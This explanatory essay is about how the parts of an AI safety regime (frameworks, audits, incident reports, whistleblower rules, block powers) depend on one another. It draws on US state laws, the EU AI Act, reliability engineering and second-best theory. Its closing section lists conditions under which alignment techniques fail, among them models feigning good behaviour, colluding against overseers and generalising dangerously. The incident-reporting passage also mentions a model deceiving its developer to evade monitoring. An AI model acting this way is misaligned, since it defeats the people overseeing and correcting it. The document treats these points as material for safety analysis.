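# How the components of an AI safety regime depend on one another

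## What are the components of an AI safety regime, and what does each do?

An AI safety regime is the set of rules, tests, reports and powers that apply to the companies building the most capable AI models and are meant to prevent severe harm from those models. Some components are set by law, and others are policies that the companies wrote for themselves, in some cases before any law required them. Legislators and companies have added and removed components piece by piece since about 2023. Removing one may stop others from working because they relied on it. It may also lead people to stop accepting what is left as a fair way to handle the risk. Or it may change little, because the component did little. Anyone who drafts or trims an AI law has to guess which of these will happen.

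New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost several components before it became law. The version that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, protected employees who reported dangers, and barred the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Legislators cut the audit and the employee protections before they passed the bill in June 2025. The release ban was still in the New York State Senate text that they passed, but it was removed in amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated as a condition of signing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's final version mostly requires disclosure.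 Companies must publish a safety policy, release a report with each new model, and give notice of serious incidents, and they face fines if they fail to do so. Whether these disclosure duties can work without the audit and the ban depends on the purpose each component served.

### What each component produces

A component can set a standard, provide information about a model or a company, check that information, or impose consequences on anyone who fails to meet the standard.

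An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision about it. Testers might measure whether a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, or whether it works around restrictions on its access. The developer's own staff are usually the first to act on the results, when they decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Governments run evaluations too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

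A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It supplies a standard, typically by naming levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level calls for. It may also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the company cannot put those safeguards in place. State laws now require frameworks but leave most of the content to the company. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, among them risk thresholds and the security of model weights (a model's learned numbers). The statute sets no threshold for dangerous capability. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill called this "a very light-touch approach". The company therefore writes the standard and its staff apply it, but the law also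 requires the company to follow its own framework, so the state attorney general can sue over a breach.

In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims or compliance against a stated standard. Unlike an outside evaluator, who examines the model, an auditor examines the company. Illinois has the most detailed audit rule of any US state, in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials and the developer's board can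 act on the findings, but the auditor can't stop a release.

Incident reporting is a duty or channel for telling an authority, or the public, about harmful or dangerous events. It provides information that no test before release can give about what went wrong once people were using the model. In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports through a portal open to both developers and the public, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The definition of an incident determines which events count as reportable. California, New York and Illinois all use the term "critical safety incident" for a short list of events, most of which involve actual death, injury or other harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially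 higher risk of catastrophe.

Whistleblower protection bars an employer from silencing or punishing employees who disclose a danger or a violation. Their disclosures provide information that the company did not choose to release, which others can use to check what it did release. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. New York's law has no equivalent section. Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, told MultiState that existing state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct.

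A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Like a safety framework, it is a standard, but a court decides only afterwards what it required, by asking what a careful developer would have done. Liability is the consequence of a harm or a breach, which means having to pay or otherwise answer for it in court. Injured people can sue for damages, or the state can sue for penalties. When a developer breaks its safety duties under the state AI laws, those laws provide only for penalty suits by the state. California and New York included "due care" in their laws' statements of purpose, but no operative section makes it a duty. Both laws leave obligations under other law in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

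The last component is a government power to stop, delay or reverse the training or release of a model. The government can impose this consequence before any harm occurs. CSIS reported that on 12 June 2026 the US federal government used an export control directive to block access by non-US citizens to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to company registration than to a licence, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts but includes no evidence about safety. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the governor's remark that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

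### One dangerous capability in a full regime

Suppose a developer has published a safety framework with this rule: if a model more than doubles the rate at which people with basic biology training can plan the production of a known pathogen, the company will not release it until a filter blocks such help. The rule places no burden on the developer until a model approaches that threshold.

The company then trains a new model, and its testers run the evaluation. They recruit 40 volunteers and give 20 of them the model and a search engine, and the other 20 only a search engine. Experts judge 13 plans from the first group workable and 4 from the second, more than three times as many, so the framework requires the filter. Engineers build it, managers approve the release, and the company publishes a report that summarises the test, its result and the safeguard.

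Up to this point, outsiders know only what the company wrote. One of the testers knows that the team tested the filter on an early version of the model and never repeated the test on the final one. Whistleblower protection lets the tester report this to the attorney general without losing their job. An auditor can also find it by comparing the dates in the test records with the steps in the framework, and would record it as a deviation.

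Three weeks after release, users find a phrasing that gets past the filter. The company learns that one of them has tried to buy materials, and it files an incident report. The authority can now combine the evaluation result, the auditor's finding about the filter and the evidence of an attempt to exploit the gap. If it has the power to block a model, it can order a withdrawal the same day. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue the company for breaking its own framework, but this is slower and leaves the model available in the meantime. Anyone harmed can also sue, and the court will ask whether a reasonably careful developer would have tested the filter again.

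In the same situation in California in December 2026, the framework, the published summary and the whistleblower protection would all exist, but no law would require an outside audit. The company would not have to report the failed filter, because nobody had yet been hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. New York's June 2025 bill would probably have required a report, since it covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" where the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, no state official could order the company to withdraw the model, and the penalty for breaking the framework could not exceed $1 million per violation.

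### What the law requires as of December 2026

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three state laws share the same core regulatory template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those duties, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

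| Component | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later | 2 August 2025 for model duties; 2 August 2026 for the Commission's enforcement powers |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 | Yes, under the code |
| Evaluation | No set tests; large developers summarise their own risk assessments at each release | Same as California | Same, for assessments under the framework due in 2028 | The Act requires evaluation of models with systemic risk |
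| Audit | No | No | Annual, from 1 January 2028 | The Act does not mandate third-party evaluation |
| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Yes, with deadlines that vary by severity under the code |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | Yes, under the code |
| New duty of care, or new right for injured people to sue | No | No | No | Not in the Act |
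| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to block a model because of its risk | No | No | No | Yes: the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in operation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* anticipated when it called SB 53 the first real test of such a statute. New York is preparing to enforce its law, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened for large developers and that Attorney General Letitia James had set up an enforcement unit. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July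 2026, making the state the first to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That duty starts in 2028, so nobody has yet carried out an audit required by a US state law of this kind. There is therefore little evidence about how the statutory components work together, and for several of them the best evidence comes from older industries.

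### Why use several components at all

Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and transport accidents, compared the protections to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each hole is a weakness, such as a capability that testers missed or a wording that gets a request past a filter. A hazard reaches people only when holes in every slice line up. Adding a slice makes this less likely, but it helps less if one cause can open holes in several slices at once.

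The picture fits some components of an AI safety regime better than others. In the imagined case, the filter and an order to withdraw the model are both slices, because either could keep the dangerous help from reaching a user. The audit fits less well because its report doesn't block any requests. It reduces the danger only if it leads someone to fix the filter or gives an authority grounds to order the withdrawal.

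## What does it mean for one component to depend on another?

If a legislature deleted the power to withdraw a model, an audit would lose more of its value than a filter would, because an audit prevents harm only if someone acts on its findings. The effect of removing a component depends on which of five relations it has to the others. Components form a chain when each works only if all the others work. They are parallel backups when each has a separate chance of stopping the same harm. Two components are complements if each is more useful when the other is present, and substitutes if each is less useful because they do the same work. Components conflict when one interferes with another so much that removing it would improve the regime.

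### Chains and backups

Suppose the law lets officials withdraw a dangerous model only after testers have detected the danger and an auditor has confirmed it. The testers detect the danger with probability 0.8, the auditor confirms a detected danger with probability 0.9, and the officials act on a confirmed danger with probability 0.7. All three steps succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the danger gets through almost half the time even though each step is fairly reliable. If the legislature then removes the officials' power to act, the last probability falls to zero, and so does the product. The process will then never stop a dangerous model, even if the testers and the auditor keep working exactly as before, at the same cost.

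For the same reason, better evaluations can only partly make up for weakness in later steps. Even perfect testers would raise the figure only to 63%. Raising the officials' 0.7 to 0.8 adds 7.2 percentage points, while raising the auditor's 0.9 to 1 adds 5.6.

The effect of removing the audit depends on how the legislature rewrites the rest. If officials may still act only on a confirmed finding, the chain stops working. If they may now act directly on what the testers report, the chain works 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, slightly more often than before. But officials will also withdraw some safe models, because no auditor catches the false alarms. They may also trust unconfirmed findings less, and if they act on only half of them, the chain works 40% of the time.

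The same three probabilities give a different result if each protection can stop the harm alone. Suppose a filter blocks a request for dangerous help with probability 0.8, staff who monitor accounts catch the user with probability 0.9, and sellers of biological materials refuse the order with probability 0.7. The harm occurs only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, so together they stop 99.4% of attempts. Without the sellers' checks, the other two still stop 98%. This loss is small compared with the collapse of the chain, but it means that 20 of every 1,000 attempts would succeed instead of 6. These figures assume that the protections fail independently.

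Real regimes combine the two patterns. In the imagined case of the filter that nobody retested, the attorney general could learn of the lapse from a whistleblower or an auditor. Suppose the whistleblower comes forward with probability 0.3, the auditor notices with probability 0.9, and the attorney general sues with probability 0.7 once informed. The attorney general then learns of the lapse 93% of the time and sues in 65.1% of cases. The chance of a lawsuit falls to 21% without the auditor and to 63% without the whistleblower. It falls to zero if the attorney general has no power to sue, however many sources of information there are.

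### A test for complements and substitutes

Many pairs of components are neither useless apart nor able to stand in for each other. Each does something alone, and the question is whether it does more or less in company. To find out, compare what component A adds when B is present with what A adds when B is absent, holding the rest of the regime fixed. The two are complements if

value(A and B) − value(B) > value(A) − value(neither).

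Economists call this property supermodularity. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as hours of testing, the business strategy researcher David Clough expresses it as a positive second partial derivative, which means that increasing one input raises the return on the other. In *Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1995) used the idea to study why modern manufacturing methods go together and how the policies of Lincoln Electric, a US maker of welding equipment, fit one another.

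Suppose a regime can include an audit, a duty of care, or both, and its value is measured by the harm it prevents. In this hypothetical example, a regime with neither is worth 0, the audit alone is worth 5, the duty alone is worth 10, and the two together are worth 25. They could be worth more together than the sum of their separate values if injured people used the audit report to show what the company had neglected, and if fear of such lawsuits made the company fix whatever the auditor found. The audit adds 25 − 10 = 15 when the duty is present and only 5 when it is absent, so the two are complements. Someone who had studied the audit only in places without a duty of care would expect removing it from the combined regime to reduce the value by 5, a third of the true loss.

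For substitutes, the inequality is reversed. The threat of lawsuits may already lead the company to hire careful checkers of its own, for example, so the official auditor finds little that they missed. Components can also conflict. If courts accepted a clean audit as proof of reasonable care, a company could stop looking for dangers outside the auditor's checklist. In the table, the separate values stay at 5 and 10, and only their combined value changes.

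| Value of both together | Relation | Effect of removing the audit | Effect of removing the duty of care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | Complements | Lose 15 | Lose 20 |
| 15 | Independent | Lose 5 | Lose 10 |
| 12 | Substitutes | Lose 2 | Lose 7 |
| 8 | Conflict | Gain 2 | Lose 3 |

A chain is the extreme case of complements, since each link is worth nothing without the others. Parallel backups count as substitutes under the same test. The sellers' checks would stop 70% of attempts alone, but they add only 14 percentage points to the filter's 80%, for a combined 94%. Backups are still worth considering separately, because people install them for when something else fails. A good backup can be expected to contribute little on average, so a low average contribution is a poor reason to remove it.

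The order of removal also matters. With complements, the first cut does more damage than the component's separate value suggests: removing the audit lowers the total value by 15, and then removing the duty of care lowers it by 10. With substitutes, removing the audit lowers the total value by only 2. A legislator might conclude that the duty of care is equally dispensable, but removing it as well lowers the total by another 10. New York cut the RAISE Act in two rounds, first the audit and employee protections and later the release ban. Even if the first round did little harm, that would not be evidence that the second did little.

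### Why these values are hard to measure

The test needs four values, one each for having both components, only the first, only the second, and neither, and a government can rarely observe all four. Eight components make 28 pairs and 256 possible combinations, and two components may complement each other only when another is present. For instance, an audit and a duty of care may strengthen each other only where courts can see the audit report.

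Researchers have had more success with companies, because there are many of them to compare. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a survey-based study of European firms between 1992 and 1996, found that the benefits of new ways of organising depended on adopting them together. This is decent evidence that complements exist in real firms. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a firm were forced to drop one practice, since well-run firms may adopt more of them.

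AI regimes offer far fewer cases, and those few overlap. Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California will not, but the two states are harder to compare because the large developers operate in both. Illinois will make these developers publish a redacted audit report, which California's attorney general can also read, so California will get some of the benefit of an audit that its own law doesn't require.

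In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on cross-border environmental harm, Van Erp, Faure and colleagues (2019) met the same difficulty in fisheries, forestry, climate policy and oil pollution. They found it hard to say which part of a successful combination made it succeed, or whether another combination would have done as well. Most of the combinations had grown piece by piece as people reacted to urgent problems and to one another, and the results were sometimes the opposite of what they intended. Oil shippers set up a voluntary compensation scheme partly to avoid strict liability (liability without proof of fault), but governments agreed to higher liability limits after several damaging spills.

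A regime that nobody designed as a whole is also hard to cut back. *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (Organizations and Markets, 2012) quotes Milgrom and Roberts, who argued that systems with strong complementarities may be difficult to change and that central direction may matter for changing them. No one directs AI safety centrally, so a legislature may amend one component while a company revises another and a court reinterprets a third.

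### Which instruments go together?

Environmental regulators have long applied pollution limits, taxes, voluntary schemes and disclosure rules to the same firms. In *Designing Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair sorted pairs of such instruments into three groups: inherently complementary, inherently counterproductive, and dependent on context. They developed the classification further in *Regulatory pluralism* (1999) and warned that adding an instrument to an existing mix can have negative effects.

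Their example of an inherently complementary pair is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme combined with ordinary pollution standards. The agency encouraged firms to reduce their releases of toxic chemicals voluntarily, often at substantial cost, and kept the existing legal limits in force. Willing firms went beyond the limits, and the others still had to meet them. With the voluntary programme alone, the others could have polluted more while the volunteers paid to clean up.

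Gunningham and Sinclair's example of an inherently counterproductive pair is an energy efficiency standard and a broad carbon tax. A tax works by leaving most of the emissions cuts to the firms that can make them cheaply. Suppose one factory can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and another for $50. Under a tax of $30 a tonne, the first factory cuts and the second pays the tax. If a standard forces the second factory to cut as well, it spends $50 on a tonne that the first might have cut for $10. The damage is mainly extra cost, since emissions may still fall, and Gunningham and Sinclair accept the standard where pollution harms a particular place, such as a river that takes the run-off from nearby farms.

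Their context-dependent pair is voluntary action by individual firms and self-regulation by an industry association. The two overlap so much that there is no general reason to combine them or to keep them apart.

The examples don't fully justify the word "inherently". Gunningham and Sinclair say that if the voluntary scheme and the legal standard aim at the same level of performance, the pair is at best duplicative. *Smart regulation*, their 2017 restatement, adds that the voluntary effort must be genuine. So even their clearest complement depends on its design. The condition matters for AI, where a company's own safety commitments supplement state law much as the 33/50 programme supplemented pollution limits. But while the pollution limits fixed a minimum, SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the developer, so a reluctant company can comply with a weak one.

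### The case for few instruments

Gunningham and Sinclair also warned against "smorgasbordism", their name for the mistake of using every complementary instrument when fewer would achieve the result. Firms can comply with only so many requirements, regulators have limited staff and money, and each added instrument makes it more likely that some will interfere with others. On this view, a legislator may improve the regime by removing a component, provided the remaining ones still achieve the result. Removing it may also help the other components directly, if it frees the regulator's staff to check incident reports they previously had no time to read.

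They preferred to begin with the least intrusive instrument that works and hold stronger ones in reserve. Australia, for example, let industry phase out a group of ozone-depleting chemicals voluntarily, but wrote into law a system of tradeable quotas that would start automatically if firms missed their targets. New Zealand similarly threatened a carbon tax. An instrument in reserve can affect behaviour for years without anyone using it. The US nuclear industry's self-regulator, for instance, relied on the government regulator behind it. The fact that a component has not been used is therefore weak evidence that it is redundant.

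Gunningham and Sinclair make an exception for harm that could be catastrophic or irreversible, which bears directly on AI safety. In such cases they advise governments to impose several instruments at once, because a nuclear plant, for example, might explode before the regulator had worked out how severe a response it needed. The exception mainly changes the timing. The principle largely still holds, because regulators of catastrophic risks also run short of staff, and high stakes don't stop components from conflicting.

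Critics of smart regulation, Gunningham and Sinclair's name for their approach, object that it neglects the institutions that have to carry it out. A regulator may lack the legal authority or the expertise to use the combination of tools that looks best in theory. Two of these critics, the British regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, also faulted the approach for saying too little about how to judge a regime's performance and adapt it when circumstances change. Gunningham and Sinclair welcomed one proposal to narrow the options to those that a country's institutions can support. They also complained that governments had taken up their slogan but chosen a "grab bag" of tools to suit their rhetoric. Van Erp and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone can deliberately design such combinations where many independent actors respond to one another. Their cases cross national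 borders, however, and a single state drafting a single AI statute has more control.

### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for an ideal arrangement cannot be met, the best arrangement still available will in general depart from the other conditions too, even though they could still be met. A legislature that drops one component usually leaves the wording of the others alone, and the theorem casts doubt on this habit.

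Law & Liberty's *How “Second-Best” Arguments Can Make Things Worse* describes a region with only one smelter of iron ore, which can therefore push the price it pays below the efficient level. If the miners form a cartel, they may push the price back up towards that level. Cartels are normally harmful, but breaking up this one while leaving the smelter alone could make matters worse. In constitutional law, Adrian Vermeule's *System Effects and the Constitution* (2009) makes the general point that departures from an ideal can offset one another. Lawson's *The Epistemology of Second Best* (2022) concludes that when the whole ideal is out of reach, it is unclear whether a partial step towards it makes things better or worse.

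Whether things are complements or substitutes also determines which way to adjust. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls an example about import duties. A country makes one good at home and imports two others, and it can't remove an existing duty on one of the imports, say coffee. Ideally it would tax neither import, but the duty leads people to buy too little coffee and too much of the home-made good. If the other import competes with both, the best duty on it is between zero and the duty on coffee. If people consume it with coffee, as they do sugar, the country should subsidise it, because cheaper sugar restores some coffee sales. If they consume it with the home-made good, the country should tax it more heavily than coffee.

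An AI law can face the same kind of choice. Suppose developers could publish either a summary of their safety tests or the full records, which are riskier to publish because they help people who want to misuse the model. In this invented example, with an auditor who sees everything, the regime is worth 19 with summaries and 16 with full records. Without the auditor, it is worth 3 with summaries, which nobody can check, and 7 with full records. Deleting the audit therefore makes full records the better rule. The theory gives New York's legislators a reason to ask whether a disclosure rule that suited the original bill, with its audit, also suits the final law without it.

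The formal theorem is narrower than this use of it. Wiens's *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2019) shows that the theorem applies to balancing goods in general, not just in economics, but only when a constraint upsets the ideal ratio for trading one good against another. Schwarz's *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* points out that Lipsey and Lancaster proved a result about such ratios and did not show that the best achievable amounts must all differ from the ideal ones. Deleting an audit fixes the amount of one component at zero, but the rule for dividing effort among the rest is still to spend the next hour or dollar where it prevents the most harm. The best division may still change, because the audit affected how much harm the other components could prevent.

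The theorem also doesn't imply that a trimmed regime is worse than none, or that removing a second component will compensate for the loss of the first. Lipsey agrees that if two parts of a system don't interact, a fault in one is no reason to alter the other, though he knew of few real cases in an economy. He also rejects the charge that the theory can justify any intervention at all. In his view, people can make improvements one at a time if they know the particular case well and watch for side effects. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a *Cato Journal* article, dismisses the theory as a blackboard exercise that can't help with public questions. That is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to calculate the best trimmed regime, since nobody has the numbers. It is a weaker objection to using the theory as a reason to re-examine the remaining components.

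Some economists would still leave the remaining rules alone when nobody knows which way to change them. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that if each further step away from an ideal rule does more damage than the last, a mistaken change does more harm than an equally large correct change does good. Lipsey replied that damage doesn't always grow this way, and that in his own model of import duties it eventually levels off. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), he argued again that the effect of any one change depends on its context. This disagreement may matter less for a trimmed AI law, because legislators often know which way to change the remaining rules. Once they have removed the auditor, outsiders can check less of what a company publishes, which is a reason to ask the company for more detail.

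## How much do extra layers protect if they can fail together?

The imagined filter, account monitors and sellers' checks together stop 99.4% of misuse attempts only if they fail independently, meaning that when one fails, the others are no more likely to fail. Real protections often share weaknesses. When they do, calculations that assume independence overstate both how safe the combination is and how much safety is lost by removing one part.

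Suppose three layers can each prevent the harm alone, and each fails 10% of the time. The chance that the first two both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If the layers are independent, the second still fails 10% of the time when the first has failed, so both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and all three fail 0.1% of the time. Removing one layer would then raise the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. In general, n independent layers that each fail with probability p will all fail with probability p^n.

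### The beta-factor model

Common-cause failure is the failure of several protections at once for one shared reason, such as a flood that stops both a reactor's main cooling pump and its spare. The nuclear industry led the study of these failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and chemical processing commonly estimate them with the beta-factor model. They assume that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables every layer at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. Then

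chance that all n layers fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

The first term is the probability of the shared cause, and the second is the probability that all the layers fail separately. The sum is approximate because it double-counts the rare cases in which both happen. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the shared cause occurs 2% of the time and each layer fails separately 8% of the time. Three layers all fail with probability 0.02 + 0.08^3, or about 2.05%. Removing one layer raises this to 0.02 + 0.08^2, or about 2.64%.

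| Layers | Chance that all fail if independent | With β = 0.1 | With β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

With β = 0.2, the three layers are about twenty times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. Removing one layer raises the risk by about 29%, compared with tenfold if the layers were independent. The absolute increases are closer, at about 6 more harms per 1,000 attempts instead of 9. The third layer therefore still helps, and 6 in 1,000 is a lot when the harm is catastrophic.

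Adding layers can never bring the risk below βp, which is 2% here. Two layers with β = 0.1 are safer than three with β = 0.2, so halving β helps more than adding a third layer. A legislature could therefore end up with a safer regime by dropping one of three similar checks and spending the savings on making the other two less alike.

The model is crude because a shared cause may disable two layers but not the third. Engineers with enough failure data use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which has a separate share of failures for each number of layers that fail together. Where data are scarce, they can estimate β from the IEC 61508 safety standard's checklist, which covers matters such as design and maintenance. AI regimes are too new for either method to produce a figure, so the 0.2 is only an illustration.

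Shared causes of failure make backups less reliable, but they make a chain, where every step has to work, more reliable. If three steps each fail 10% of the time independently, all of them work 73% of the time. With β = 0.2, they all work about 76% of the time, because the failures coincide more often and so affect fewer occasions.

### Programs written separately

The classic test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method should produce very reliable results if the teams make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do by comparing 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California,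 Irvine.

Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide, from 15 conditions, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. For each test, they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

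Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 7 tests in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed together. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain them. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places.

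The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had used a "casual programming process" and too little testing, and that UCLA's own studies had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA studies had never tested for statistical independence. UCLA had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, and joint failures defeat a vote. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which had reached the same conclusion and included one of the critics, John Kelly, among its researchers.

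Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, but their data also show that redundancy helped, and they did not claim otherwise. On average, a vote among three of their programs failed about 4 times in 100,000, some 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed roughly 600 times less often. Someone who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have greatly overestimated how safe the result was.

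In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used 23 models to write programs in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometry error, even though they were written in different languages by models from different companies.

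Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But much of that gain came from outvoting a single very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three members make.

### Uneven difficulty is enough

It is tempting to blame joint failures on shared training or copied methods, and to hope that more separation would cure them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separation alone can't. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program picked at random fails on input x. Two programs picked separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)^2. Averaging over all inputs gives

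chance that both fail = (average of θ)^2 + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence implies, even if the programmers had no contact with each other.

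The same reasoning applies to teams that test AI models for dangers. Suppose each of three teams misses 10% of dangers overall. Nine in ten dangers are ordinary, and each team misses 5% of those. The rest are subtle, and each team misses 55% of those. About 1.7% of dangers get past all three teams (0.9 × 0.05^3 + 0.1 × 0.55^3), compared with 0.1% if the teams' misses were independent. With only two teams, about 3.3% get through. Adding the third team roughly halves the risk, which is a worthwhile improvement but much less than the tenfold reduction that independence would give.

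Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs, each failing on about 2 inputs in 10,000, would be needed for a majority vote to fail on fewer than one in a billion. They had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they assumed a pattern they thought reasonable. Under that assumption, the vote would need 17 programs, compared with 5 if the programs failed independently. They also found that adding programs makes a wrong answer more likely on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. Similarly, a regulator who polls more experts about a danger that most of them misunderstand becomes more likely to get the wrong answer.

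In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, because joint failures would be too rare to observe in any feasible number of tests. The problem is likely to be at least as great for AI catastrophes, which people hope never to observe.

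### Do alignment techniques fail for the same reasons?

AI developers often describe their protections as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how much those protections overlap. They looked at seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as people intend, and at seven conditions that could defeat such techniques:

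- cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires;
- capability: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- deception: models begin early in training to feign good behaviour;
- collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people or systems overseeing them;
- emergent misalignment: training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ones;
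- evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- generalisation: models behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai drew on the research literature and their own reasoning to judge whether each condition would create a non-negligible chance that each technique fails. The table gives their verdicts.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
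| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers against written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
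| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
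| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

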